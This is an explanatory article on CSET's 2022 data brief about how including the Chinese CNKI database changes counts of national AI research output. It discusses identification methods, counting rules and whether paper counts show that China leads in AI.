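# CSET's 2022 Brief on Counting AI Research in English- and Chinese-Language Sources

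## What did the brief ask, and what did it find?

*Counting AI Research* is a short statistical study of how many artificial intelligence (AI) papers countries publish and how much the count depends on the language of the sources. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, published it as a data brief by Daniel Chou in July 2022. Chou counted the papers in one large collection with and without those from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the largest database of Chinese academic publications. He found that China leads in the volume of AI research by more than many English-language sources suggest.

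CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and gives policymakers data on the security implications of new technologies. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the State Department, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and officials in the intelligence community have asked it for briefings. Chou is a data scientist at CSET who previously analyzed text and geospatial data for government clients at Defense Group, according to CSET's *Daniel Chou* page.

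### Why governments count papers

A published paper lists its date and its authors' institutions, so anyone with a good database can count papers by country and year. The brief's introduction mentions two official uses for these counts, which help assess how innovative a country is and whether a funding program has had an effect. Rivalry between the United States and China has added to the demand, because governments want to measure each side's strength in technology. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* notes that the policy community increasingly uses research output to do this.

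Before the brief, the figures that reached policymakers often came from databases of mostly English-language work. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, an edition of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, is a typical case. It took its counts from Microsoft Academic Graph, an index of scholarly literature that Microsoft then maintained. By those counts, China produced 18.0 percent of the world's AI journal papers in 2020, the United States 12.3 percent and the European Union 8.6 percent. China had led the other two since 2017.

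CSET's earlier paper *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) showed that the results of a simple model of national competition in AI depend strongly on how analysts identify AI papers and which datasets they use. The 2022 brief examines the effect of one of those choices, whether to include a Chinese-language database.

### What English-language databases miss

CNKI is a commercial platform directed by Tsinghua University in Beijing. It holds the full text of journal articles, dissertations, conference proceedings and newspapers, and it dominates the Chinese market for academic information. Its journal articles are overwhelmingly in Chinese. OpenAlex, a large index of the world's scholarly works, has labeled some CNKI papers as English, but *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) reports that 99 percent of a random sample of these were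 in Chinese when checked by hand. The same study finds that OpenAlex has largely stopped adding CNKI's records. A change like that can make China's output appear to fall even if Chinese researchers are publishing as much as before.

Before the brief, a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave one rough indication of how much literature an English-language search leaves out. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020) traced several decades of AI papers from the two countries by searching Scopus, Elsevier's database of abstracts and citations, for 64 AI terms. They estimated that China's yearly total first matched the American one between 2008 and 2009. However, their method did not capture publications in languages other than English, and they warned that their figures for China were probably a significant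 underestimate.

To illustrate the gap, Ish and colleagues at RAND searched for a single term. "Machine learning" returned 4,365 papers with a Chinese affiliation on Scopus, and the Chinese equivalent, 机器学习, returned 10,733 results on CNKI on August 21, 2019. They read this as a sign of "rough parity" between the English and Mandarin literatures, although the CNKI count was almost two and a half times the Scopus count. Perhaps they were allowing for the looseness of the test. They cite work by Qingnan Xie and Richard Freeman, who had also found parity for Chinese scientific articles in general.

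The test was loose. The Scopus query searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the term and kept only papers with an institution in China. Ish and colleagues give only the search term and date for the CNKI query, so a reader cannot tell whether the 10,733 results include dissertations, newspaper articles, or papers that mention machine learning only in passing. Some articles may be in both databases, and the result for this one phrase may not hold for the other 63. The search is good evidence that the missing literature was large, but it is poor evidence of its exact size and does not show how the two literatures had grown over time.

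If thousands of Chinese-language papers belong in China's total, then China caught up with the United States no later than the RAND study's Scopus data suggest, and possibly some years sooner. That date was already uncertain, because a second measure in the same study, which compares the two countries term by term and then averages the lag, put it in mid-2011.

### One corpus, with CNKI and without it

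Chou asked how including CNKI changes the trends in AI publications. He presents the trends from CSET's merged corpus with and without CNKI. CSET had already built this corpus by combining several databases and removing duplicates, so a paper that appears in more than one database counts once. This design avoids the main weakness of the RAND comparison, which used results from two different search engines.

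Six sources made up the corpus in 2022. Besides CNKI, CSET lists:

- Web of Science, the citation database of the company Clarivate
- Dimensions, a research database from the company Digital Science
- Microsoft Academic Graph
- arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication
- Papers With Code, a site that links machine-learning papers to their software

In May 2022 the collection held more than 270 million documents, according to CSET's documentation for one of its public tools, which used the corpus from 2010 onward. CSET got CNKI's content through East View, a distributor in Minneapolis. That supply later ended, and the CSET figures in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) leave out papers without an English title or abstract, as well as many Chinese journals.

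The design is useful because the two counts differ only in whether they include CNKI. Any errors in the other five databases appear in both counts, so the gap between the two trends is CNKI's contribution. The size of that contribution still depends on how CSET identifies AI papers in Chinese, since a rule that works on English abstracts does not automatically work on Chinese ones.

Chou's comparison is by database, which closely but not perfectly matches a comparison by language. CSET calls the other five sources "predominantly" English-language, so they may include some papers in Chinese or other languages.

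CSET acknowledges in the introduction that there may be times when an analyst should keep CNKI separate from the other sources. Someone who wants to know how much Chinese work foreign researchers are likely to read would have good reason to do so. The combined count is better for measuring all the AI research that a country's institutions publish, because papers written in Chinese are research too.

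The brief measures research output by counting publications, which its introduction contrasts with using citations to assess quality. A paper that nobody cited therefore adds as much to a country's total as one that changed the field. Chou makes the modest and defensible claim that the number of papers is an indicator of interest in a subject.

### The result

CSET found that China's lead in AI research output is "greater than many English-language sources suggest". This implies that English-language sources already show a lead, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* does, and including CNKI widens it. CSET's summary gives no yearly totals for either country and does not name the year in which China overtook the United States, with or without CNKI.

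China's lead was almost certain to widen when CSET added a Chinese national database to its corpus. Once CSET has removed the duplicates, adding a database cannot lower any country's count, and that database's papers come mostly from Chinese institutions. The size and timing of the change are more informative than its direction, but the one-sentence summary gives little detail about either.

Other studies can't supply the missing dates either. The RAND researchers added up search results from Scopus and found that China drew level in 2008 or 2009. The AI Index used journal papers in Microsoft Academic Graph and found that China had the largest share from 2017. Both counts rest on mainly English-language data, but they differ by about eight years because they cover different kinds of publication and define AI differently, so a crossover year is meaningful only alongside the method used to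 calculate it.

### What CNKI makes visible

*The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and two colleagues, 2021), an earlier CSET study of AI papers from China's military and police, gives a better sense of what an analyst loses without CNKI. Its figures are the most lopsided in this literature. The study covered the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. It counted every scholarly paper from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author who listed one of these organizations as an affiliation.

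Across all subjects, 83 percent of the papers were in Chinese venues. For AI the share was 93 percent, with 51,602 papers available only in CNKI and 3,734 published elsewhere, mostly in English. An analyst using only English-language databases would have seen roughly one in fifteen of the AI papers. Between 2017 and 2019, the forces' output of AI papers grew by an average of 18 percent a year, while their output on all subjects shrank by about 3 percent a year.

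These were open publications, and many had little to do with weapons. Murdick and colleagues found that 12 percent of the AI papers had co-authors from the forces' hospitals or other medical bodies. The papers also covered applications to policing and war, including facial recognition, tracking multiple targets and navigating underwater vehicles.

In the same study, Murdick and colleagues sorted the papers into research clusters, groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers outside the group. Security-force papers from CNKI fell into 1,690 clusters with a strong AI component, and the forces had also published in English in all but one of these. Their English-language papers appeared in another 742 clusters. A reader without Chinese could still have learned nearly every subject on which the forces were working, at least at the level of broad topics, but would have badly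 misjudged the amount of work. CNKI therefore matters a great deal for a study of volume like the 2022 brief, though its value for spotting new topics is less obvious from these data.

Some organizations' known AI papers, though, are all in CNKI. In a supplement for CSET that appeared shortly before the brief, Chou extended the analysis to 2020 and to more institutions. He looked at two parts of the PLA that observers regard as drivers of its AI effort, the Strategic Support Force (then responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare) and the Equipment Development Department. For 2010 to 2020, he identified few AI papers from either one in CNKI and none elsewhere. Chou suggests that their staff may publish under other affiliations, or that secret work never reaches a journal, in which case even a fuller database would miss it.

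Universities run by the PLA, by contrast, had been publishing more AI research outside CNKI since 2017, though they still published more in it. The change had gone further at the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, among them Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. They do technical work of interest to the PLA, though most of their students are civilians. For CSET, Chou counted 3,802 AI publications from the Seven Sons outside CNKI in 2018 and 3,781 in it.

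The two figures are nearly equal. The difference of 21 papers is too small to be meaningful by itself, and a slightly different list of search terms could have reversed it. A count that leaves out CNKI misses about half of these universities' AI research from 2018, compared with more than nine-tenths of the security forces' AI research over the preceding decade. Neither proportion is a reliable estimate for China as a whole, because the country's AI papers come largely from civilian universities with their own publishing habits.

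The Seven Sons also show that the effect of CNKI can change within a few years. Before 2018 they published most of their AI research in Chinese-language venues, but they have since shifted toward English-language journals and conferences. If other Chinese universities have done the same, CNKI adds proportionally less to China's count each year, and the correction that Chou measured in 2022 would now be too large. The police ministry's researchers show no sign of this shift. Their AI output grew through 2020, and most of the increase was in Chinese journals.

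## How were AI papers identified and credited to countries?

To draw his two trend lines, Chou needed a single list of papers without duplicates, a rule for deciding which papers were about AI, and a rule for crediting each one to a country. The introduction to CSET's *Counting AI Research* names the sources and the comparison but not these rules. Other CSET papers from the same years describe the rules in detail, and some mention how the brief found its AI papers.

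### Duplicates and unlinked papers

An article by a Chinese team may have separate records in Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph and CNKI, and CSET's software has to match them. Murdick and colleagues describe the 2020 method in an appendix to *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*. The software standardized titles, abstracts and authors' last names, then merged records that agreed on at least three of six items: the title, abstract, year, authors' last names, digital object identifier (DOI, a permanent code for an article) and, for records within one database, references.

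By 2024 CSET had relaxed the rule to require agreement on only two items, at least one of which had to be the title, abstract, citations or DOI (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, 2024). CSET ignored any title, abstract or DOI that occurred more than ten times in the corpus, because a title like "Editorial" would match thousands of unrelated records. Chou's brief came out between the two versions of the rule.

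Both rules can fail to match records of the same paper in different languages. Suppose CNKI has an article's title, abstract and authors in Chinese characters, while Web of Science has them in English. Only the year and the DOI can match, and the 2020 rule requires three matching items. Those two are enough for the 2024 rule, but only if both records include the DOI. Many CNKI records also have an English title and abstract, and then either rule can work. The *Documentation* for the current corpus, published by CSET's public data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists matching across languages as a known limitation.

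A missed match between CNKI and another source makes China's lead look bigger, because a paper already in the data is counted again when CNKI is added. A false match makes the lead look smaller, because it merges two different papers into one.

In some studies, CSET also leaves out papers that neither cite nor are cited by another paper in the corpus. It did this throughout *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*. In the 2021 study of China's security forces, Murdick and colleagues counted only papers that contain references. Chou mentions no such filter in the brief's introduction or in his supplement on the security forces, so there is no sign that he applied one, though his colleagues did in both earlier and later work.

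A paper may lack links only because a database recorded its references badly, so the filter could change the result. If CNKI's citation data were less complete than the other sources', the filter would remove relatively more Chinese papers and narrow the gap between the two trends.

### How the brief found AI papers

The brief's main counts very probably come from a keyword search, which treats a paper as AI research if its text contains a term from a fixed list. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) cites the brief as earlier CSET work that counted AI papers by country this way. Aiken and colleagues also cite the brief as an example of a keyword query.

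Chou explained for CSET that he also used keywords in his supplement, "for consistency across languages". In a note there, he refers readers to the then forthcoming brief, which discusses this method and two alternatives. One combines an AI classifier for English papers with keywords for Chinese ones. The other groups papers into clusters by their citations and selects the clusters with enough AI papers.

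CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, a public tool that drew on the same six sources in 2022, identified AI papers differently from the brief. It used the classifier and then added any paper that matched a list of English and Chinese phrases, so its totals could differ from the brief's even though the underlying papers were the same.

Schoeberl and colleagues print CSET's list of 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords. CSET's analysts built the English and Chinese lists separately in 2019 and 2020. They started from obvious terms such as "machine learning", looked at which other terms appeared in the same papers, and kept those that tended to occur in relevant work. Broad English terms such as "image processing", "pattern recognition" and "hierarchical model" will match some papers that few researchers would call AI.

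To test the English half, Schoeberl and colleagues used arXiv, where authors choose subject labels for their papers and volunteer editors check them. They treated six labels as AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, robotics and multiagent systems. Of the papers the keyword search returned, 79 percent had one of these labels (its precision). The search found 62 percent of all the papers with such a label (its recall).

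At those rates, for every 100 real AI papers, the search returns about 78 papers, of which 62 are about AI and 16 are not. The 16 wrongly included papers partly offset the 38 missed ones, so the total count is more accurate than the list of papers. If the error rates were the same in both languages, a comparison between them would still be fair.

However, CSET had not tested the Chinese search. Schoeberl and colleagues acknowledge this and advise careful manual review of the results. As a hypothetical example, if the Chinese search found 80 of every 100 AI papers and also returned 40 irrelevant ones, it would count 120 papers where the English search would count 78. China would gain from the difference in error rates alone. The errors could just as easily run the other way. The lack of testing is the most serious weakness in the brief's method, because Chou set out to measure CNKI's contribution.

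The direction of the error is unclear from the Chinese list. It has no equivalent for "image processing" or "feature extraction", so a Chinese-only paper on either subject may go uncounted while a similar English paper counts. Four of its 35 terms are different ways of writing "face recognition", and another four are kinds of neural network that a plain text search for the general term, 神经网络, would find anyway. But 监督学习 ("supervised learning") also matches the usual Chinese terms for unsupervised and semi-supervised learning, which need separate entries in English, so the shorter Chinese list covers more than its length suggests.

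Keyword lists can also be less accurate for older papers. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) tested an earlier CSET list of 100 terms on arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019 and got a precision of 76 percent and a recall of only 43 percent. The list did best on papers from 2019, the year CSET wrote it, and steadily worse on earlier ones. If it missed more of the older papers, as Dunham and colleagues suggest such lists may, it would make AI research appear to grow faster than it did. The same problem could affect the brief's trends as well as its totals.

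### Four methods, four Chinese shares

Schoeberl and colleagues also ran four identification methods on the same 72.6 million papers from the merged corpus. The corpus still included CNKI, and they kept papers from 2010 onward with at least one citation link. Besides keywords, they tried:

- fields of study, which compare a paper's text with descriptions of academic fields drawn from Wikipedia and its sources, and count the paper if AI or machine learning is among its three best-matching subfields
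- the AI classifier, a language model that learned from arXiv's labels to judge a paper by its English title and abstract
- research clusters, which count every paper in a cluster if most of the papers that CSET could assess there were about AI

They measured recall again on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, since a good method should find nearly all of those papers. The ratios in this table are calculated from their rounded percentages.

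| Method | AI papers found | Chinese share | US share | China-to-US ratio | Precision / recall on arXiv | Recall on conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 3.4 | 79% / 62% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 3.2 | 80% / 64% | 44% |
| AI classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 2.7 | 89% / 87% | 81% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 2.7 | 89% / 72% | 76% |

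China is far ahead in this corpus whichever method is used, but the size of its lead depends on the method. The US share hardly changes, while China's ranges over nine percentage points and is highest with keyword search. If Chou relied on keywords, his count with CNKI is probably toward the upper end of what CSET's methods would have produced.

The classifier's scores somewhat overstate its performance, because it learned from arXiv's labels and its training data included many of the conference papers. But some of its apparent mistakes are reasonable. For example, it rejected a conference paper about sales on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, which has little to do with AI. The classifier still does much better than keywords on English text, and Schoeberl and colleagues recommend it there. They recommend keywords for Chinese text, where the classifier does not work.

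The four methods often selected different papers. Together they selected about 5 million, but only 595,000 of these, or about 12 percent, appeared in the results of all four. Of the papers that keyword search found, 28 percent appeared in no other method's results.

China's share of AI papers is 44 percent with the keyword search and 38 percent with the classifier, and most of the difference must come from what each method treats as AI. The classifier needs English text and the keyword search does not, but few of the keyword results lacked English. An English title or abstract appeared in 96 percent of them and a Chinese one in 26 percent, so at least 22 percent had both and at most 4 percent had no English. Even if all the papers without English were credited to China, removing them would lower its share only to about 42 percent.

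This overlap is another reason not to treat the comparison with and without CNKI as a comparison between languages. A paper in a Chinese journal can have an English title and abstract, and an English search can find it if the database includes the journal. An analyst who leaves out CNKI mainly loses coverage of its journals, and only some of the missing papers are ones that an English reader could not have searched for.

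### Different parts of AI, different years

The definition of AI affects the measured timing of China's rise as well as its size. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick and colleagues used an earlier version of the classifier to compare regions' shares of the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers from 2010 to 2019. China passed the United States in computer vision in 2017, in AI as a whole in 2018, and in robotics in 2019. The United States still led China in language processing in 2019.

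Those years apply to highly cited papers in English, so they don't show when China took the lead in volume. For the same top 1 percent, the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, had projected that China would pass the United States in 2025, seven years later than CSET's result. Murdick and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. The institute used Microsoft Academic Graph's own AI label, and only 29 percent of the papers overlapped with CSET's. It inferred countries partly from institutions' names and websites and from the language of the articles, and credited 10 percent of them to a different country than CSET did. It also handled ties in citation counts differently.

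### Crediting papers to countries

CSET credits a paper to the country of the institution that an author lists on it, regardless of the author's citizenship. For example, a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American count.

In the 2023 comparison, between 18 and 22 percent of the AI papers had no known country, depending on the method. That group was larger than the American share under all four methods. If CNKI's records lacked affiliations more often than those of other sources, China's total would be too low. But 35 percent of papers on arXiv, which is almost entirely in English, also had no known country, and many of those could be American.

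CSET uses full counting, which counts a paper once for every country with an affiliated author, because a list of authors doesn't show how much each one contributed. In CSET's country tracker, for example, a paper by two French authors and one Spanish author counts once for France and once for Spain. The brief very likely uses full counting too, since it was CSET's standard practice.

The main alternative is fractional counting, which divides credit for a paper among the countries involved. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) applies it to OpenAlex and finds that China's share of AI papers rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to nearly 36 percent in 2025. Murdick and colleagues (2020) credited joint papers between China, the United States and the European Union to none of them. They reported that this had little effect overall,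 because only 4 percent of the AI papers had affiliations in more than one country. It can matter more for a country whose researchers often work with foreign partners.

### What happens when CNKI is added

In an invented example of ten papers, four have only American authors, four have only Chinese authors, and two are joint. Adding CNKI brings in five more papers, all by Chinese authors and none in the other databases. Under fractional counting, each country gets half a credit for each joint paper.

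| | US papers | Chinese papers | US share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting, without CNKI | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Full counting, with CNKI | 6 | 11 | 40% |
| Fractional counting, without CNKI | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Fractional counting, with CNKI | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Adding CNKI lowers the American share of papers by a third, even though American researchers published the same papers either way. Someone who compared an old chart without CNKI to a new one with it could easily mistake this for an American decline. The number of papers is safer for comparing such charts, because adding CNKI barely changes it for a country that publishes little in Chinese journals.

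Under full counting, both countries get credit for joint papers, so shares can add up to more than 100 percent. Before CNKI is added, each country is credited with 60 percent of the papers. The counting rule also affects the ratio between the two countries. With CNKI, China leads by five papers under either rule, but its total is 1.8 times the American total under full counting and twice the American total under fractional counting.

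The example assumes that the five new papers are only in CNKI. In the supplement, Chou's comparison set was the merged corpus "with all CNKI publications removed", which could mean that papers found in both CNKI and Web of Science were removed too. The count without CNKI must still include those papers, or the gap will include work that English-language databases already had. A missed duplicate has a similar effect. If one of the five were a second record of a Chinese paper already on the list, China's correct total under full counting would be 10 and the US share 43 percent.

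## Does a larger paper count mean that China leads in AI?

A larger paper count shows that a country's institutions publish more AI research. To conclude that the country is winning an AI race, one also has to assume that more papers mean more influential papers, that influential papers lead to better AI systems, and that the country with the best systems gains the most from them. Any of these can be false even if the count is right.

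### Who has used the brief

The brief seems to have played little part in arguments about an AI race. The works that cite it are mostly CSET's own and do so on questions of method. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, an article on best practices, refers readers to it on how the choice of sources affects results, and other CSET papers cite its keyword search. No congressional testimony, government report, outside think-tank paper or news story is known to rely on it, although some press coverage from 2022 may exist.

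Policymakers and journalists have used CSET's other products more visibly than the brief. CSET analyst Luong (2024) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China had become a leader in AI research, judging by its publications, citations and participation in top conferences. Luong used data from the Country Activity Tracker, which in 2022 drew on the same corpus as the brief. According to CSET's summary, *Inside the AI research boom* (2024), the news site Axios used ETO data in a May 2024 story reporting that China had overtaken the United States and now published the most research in over half of the main branches of AI.

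### The wider story about China's lead

Most claims that China leads in AI because it publishes more rest on other counts. A prominent example is *DeepSeek and the New Geopolitics of AI*, a July 2025 report by Daniel Hook, chief executive of Digital Science. Hook used the company's Dimensions database, one of the mainly English-language sources in CSET's 2022 corpus. The company's announcement, by Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, gives these figures:

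- The world published just under 10,000 AI papers in 2000 and 60,000 in 2024.
- China's output in 2024 matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined.
- Chinese research attracted more than 40 percent of global citation attention.
- China had 30,000 active AI researchers, and 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024.
- The United States still had the strongest AI startups, though China was catching up fast.

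Hook reads these figures geopolitically, saying that governments now treat AI as a strategic asset, like energy or military capability, and that China is using its advantage. He thinks the chatbot that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 shows that China can work around American chip restrictions and "dominate AI development at scale". The chatbot is good evidence of its developers' skill, but much weaker evidence that China's lead in published papers made it possible.

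Some press coverage limited its claims to research. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reported the counts and attributed the broader claims to Hook. Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research* went further, saying that new research suggests China is "leading the global AI race".

The size of the lead also depends on what counts as AI. According to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), a white paper from Fudan University and two partners credited China with 273,900 AI publications in 2024, or 29 percent of the world total. That implies about 940,000 papers worldwide, nearly 16 times as many as Digital Science counted, though China comes first in both counts. The white paper is about AI for science, so it probably includes many papers that apply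 AI in other fields.

A paper count is easily mistaken for evidence that a country leads in AI, as happened with a study that Chou co-authored. For CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), Hannas, Chou and two colleagues searched the merged corpus, CNKI and other sources for Chinese work that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, humanlike abilities. They selected 850 papers from 2018 to 2022, largely by hand. Ynetnews' *China takes the lead in AI research, prompting concerns over global competition* presented this number as proof that China was ahead of the United States. But the study had no matching set of American papers, so it could not show which country was ahead. *China's Cognitive AI Research* also states that the 850 papers do not represent Chinese AI research in general.

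### What volume can show

The number of papers still matters. Papers take people, time and usually money, so a large and growing output is evidence of sustained effort. Graduate students learn to do research partly by writing papers, so the count is also a rough guide to how many researchers a country is training. A broad base of researchers can adopt new methods quickly, wherever they originate. The 850 papers in the CSET study had more than 2,000 authors and came from 370 Chinese institutions, so even this narrow set reflects work well beyond a few famous laboratories.

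Including Chinese-language papers can also reveal institutions and uses of AI that an English-only count misses. For example, Chou found AI papers from the PLA's Strategic Support Force only in CNKI. While selecting their 850 papers, Hannas and colleagues at CSET set aside thousands on more routine subjects, such as self-driving cars, drones, "safe cities" and teaching. They also passed over an unusually large number on recognizing faces, gaits and emotions, because the technology was old. Those papers reveal little about the most advanced research, but an analyst studying how Chinese institutions apply AI to surveillance would start with them.

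### Are the papers influential?

*Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 preprint from OpenAI, ranked in the highest citation percentile for computer science that year, according to CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*. It adds only one paper to the American total in a count of publications.

Researchers whose careers depend on publishing also have a reason to write more papers, whether or not they have more to report. Hannas and colleagues say that poor or fake scholarship plagued China for decades. The CSET comparison quotes three researchers who wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2021 that China's AI output was rising fast but "truly original ideas and breakthrough technologies are lacking".

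Citations are the usual check on quality, though critics argue that Chinese researchers inflate them by citing one another. The Quincy Institute, a think tank in Washington, reports that 57 percent of citations to Chinese papers in all sciences came from within China, compared with 37 percent for American papers. It counters the criticism by saying that China also does well in the journals of the Nature Index, where reviewers from around the world apply common standards. China's large output also explains some of the domestic citations. A country that writes 40 percent of the papers in a field would get about 40 percent of its citations from home even if nobody favored compatriots.

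Shares of papers at selective conferences aren't skewed by researchers citing work from their own country, because reviewers choose the papers before anyone has cited them. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 top AI conferences rose from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019, while the American share slipped from 55 to 51 percent. China therefore gained ground at selective conferences too, but the United States was still well ahead there in 2019.

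### Who leads in highly cited papers?

Studies of highly cited AI papers differ on when China took the lead, and one ranks the United States first for a period that ends in 2022. The table includes CSET's own counts and a study by the newspaper Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier, which used about 800 keywords to find AI papers. KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* describes the Nikkei and Elsevier study.

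| Study | Threshold for "highly cited" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Murdick and colleagues (2020) | Top 1 percent | China passed the US in 2018 |
| CSET, conference and citation comparison | Top 5 percent | Parity in 2019 |
| CSET, best-practices article | Top 10 percent, by subject field | China passed the US in 2016 |
| KrASIA, on Nikkei and Elsevier | Top 10 percent | China passed the US in 2019 |
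| ETO's *The state of global AI research* (2024) | Top 10 percent of AI articles in each year | US 36 percent, China 31 percent for 2017–2022 |

The threshold alone cannot explain these results, since three studies use the top 10 percent and still disagree. The two CSET studies also found their AI papers differently, using research clusters in the study with a top-5-percent threshold and the AI classifier in the best-practices article.

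The most puzzling difference is between the best-practices article and ETO, because both come from CSET and both use the top 10 percent. Much of the difference probably arises because ETO ranked AI articles by citations against other AI articles from the same year, while the best-practices article ranked each paper within its subject field.

An invented example shows how the choice of baseline could reverse the result. Suppose an AI paper needs 50 citations to reach the top tenth of AI papers, but only 20 to reach the top tenth of all computer science papers. Six American and four Chinese AI papers have at least 50 citations, and another five American and ten Chinese AI papers have between 20 and 49. The United States leads by 6 to 4 on the AI baseline, but China leads by 14 to 11 on the computer science baseline.

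ETO's other figures fit this explanation. American authors contributed to 18 percent of all AI articles and 36 percent of the highly cited ones, while Chinese authors contributed to 25 percent of all articles and 31 percent of the highly cited ones. About one in five American articles was highly cited, compared with about one in eight Chinese articles. If American papers are concentrated near the top in citations, a stricter baseline will favor the United States.

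The corpus may matter as well. ETO left out articles that were only in Chinese, and the best-practices article probably did the same in effect, since its classifier needs English text. But CNKI could still have raised China's result in that article, because it supplied Chinese papers that had English abstracts, and its Chinese-language papers cite other Chinese work. If the two datasets contained different amounts of CNKI, both the list of papers and their citation counts would differ.

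### Two answers on machine learning

In the best-practices article, CSET also compared its data with that of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank whose Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries by their highly cited papers. The tracker has also contributed to the race narrative. Computer Weekly reported that, according to the tracker, China produced 33.2 percent of highly cited publications in advanced data analytics from 2019 to 2023 and the United States produced 14.4 percent. It said this painted a "bleak picture" of Western countries' strength.

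CSET applied methods similar to ASPI's to its own corpus for two subjects, machine learning and natural language processing. Both organizations looked at papers from 2018 to 2022 in the top 10 percent by citations, but their methods differed in four ways.

| | CSET | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of papers | Merged corpus | Web of Science |
| Method of finding them | Fields of study | Keywords in titles and abstracts |
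| Credit for joint papers | Full counting | Fractional counting, weighted by author |
| Citation baseline | Papers in the same subject field | Papers that ASPI's keywords found |
| Leader in machine learning | United States | China |
| Leader in language processing | United States | Roughly equal |

CSET changed all four at once, so its comparison cannot show how much each one contributed. CSET's corpus included arXiv, where private AI laboratories often post their latest work, and this could raise the American total. ASPI's weighted credit could lower it, because a paper with four authors in China and one in the United States adds only 0.2 to the American total.

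CSET's own results also seem to conflict. China had more highly cited AI papers overall from 2018 to 2022, yet the United States led in machine learning and language processing. Computer vision may explain this, since it made up 32 percent of the AI articles in ETO's data for 2017 to 2022 and Chinese researchers concentrated on it more than American researchers did. But CSET used its classifier to identify AI papers as a whole and fields of study to identify papers in the two subjects, so some of the conflict may come from the difference in methods.

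### Papers that belong to both countries

Many highly cited AI papers have authors in both the United States and China, so the two countries are not entirely separate competitors. In CSET's data for 2021, US-Chinese collaborations made up 28 percent of the highly cited AI papers with an American affiliation and about 17 percent of those with a Chinese one.

Because both percentages describe the same joint papers, we can use them to calculate the ratio between the two countries' totals. For every 100 highly cited American papers there were about 165 Chinese ones, and 28 papers were on both lists. Full counting includes those 28 in both totals, which makes the countries look more evenly matched than they were in their separate work. Without the joint papers, there are 72 American papers and 137 Chinese ones, so the ratio of Chinese to American papers rises from about 1.65 to 1.9.

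International collaboration can also affect the comparison. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023), which covers 2000 to 2019, found that the United States had 17,760 more AI publications than China, a lead of 14 percent. Counting only work that each country did alone reduced the lead to 2,630 publications, or 2.5 percent. If the study credited US-Chinese papers to both countries, those papers don't affect the gap, so most of the American lead came from work with countries other than China.

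Joint papers also tend to attract more citations. CSET reports that across all fields from 2010 to 2022, 33 percent of China's international collaborations were highly cited (again the top 10 percent), compared with 10 percent of its other papers. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) reports a similar pattern for AI. This does not prove that collaboration improves a paper, since stronger researchers may find foreign partners more easily, and a joint paper has a ready audience in two countries. Much of China's gain on the United States in highly cited AI papers came from work without foreign co-authors, so American help does not fully explain China's rise.

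Full counting also does not show who led the work. Bloomberg's *China Closing In on US as Leader in Global Science, Study Shows* (2025) describes an analysis of almost 6 million papers in all sciences, which found that scientists based in China held 45 percent of the leadership roles in US-Chinese studies in 2023, up from 30 percent in 2010.

### From research to AI systems

Even highly cited papers are only one input to technology. Companies and armed forces often keep their work private, and CSET warns that paper counts are especially incomplete in the fields these organizations dominate. It is unclear which country's research is undercounted more, because American companies and Chinese military laboratories both have reasons for secrecy.

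Countries that publish similar numbers of papers can differ widely in the products they build. In 2023, China and the United States published almost the same number of papers on generative AI, 12,450 and 12,030 respectively, according to *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. But the United States produced 109 foundation models that year, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and similar products, while China produced 20. ITIF attributes much of the American strength to companies that do their own research and quickly turn it into products.

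The countries may also contribute at different stages of research. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) finds that China leads in emerging areas across most of the fields it examined. The United States keeps an advantage, notably in AI, on measures of "prescience", which are meant to identify work that anticipates later research. So a country can publish the most papers on a promising subject that researchers elsewhere started.

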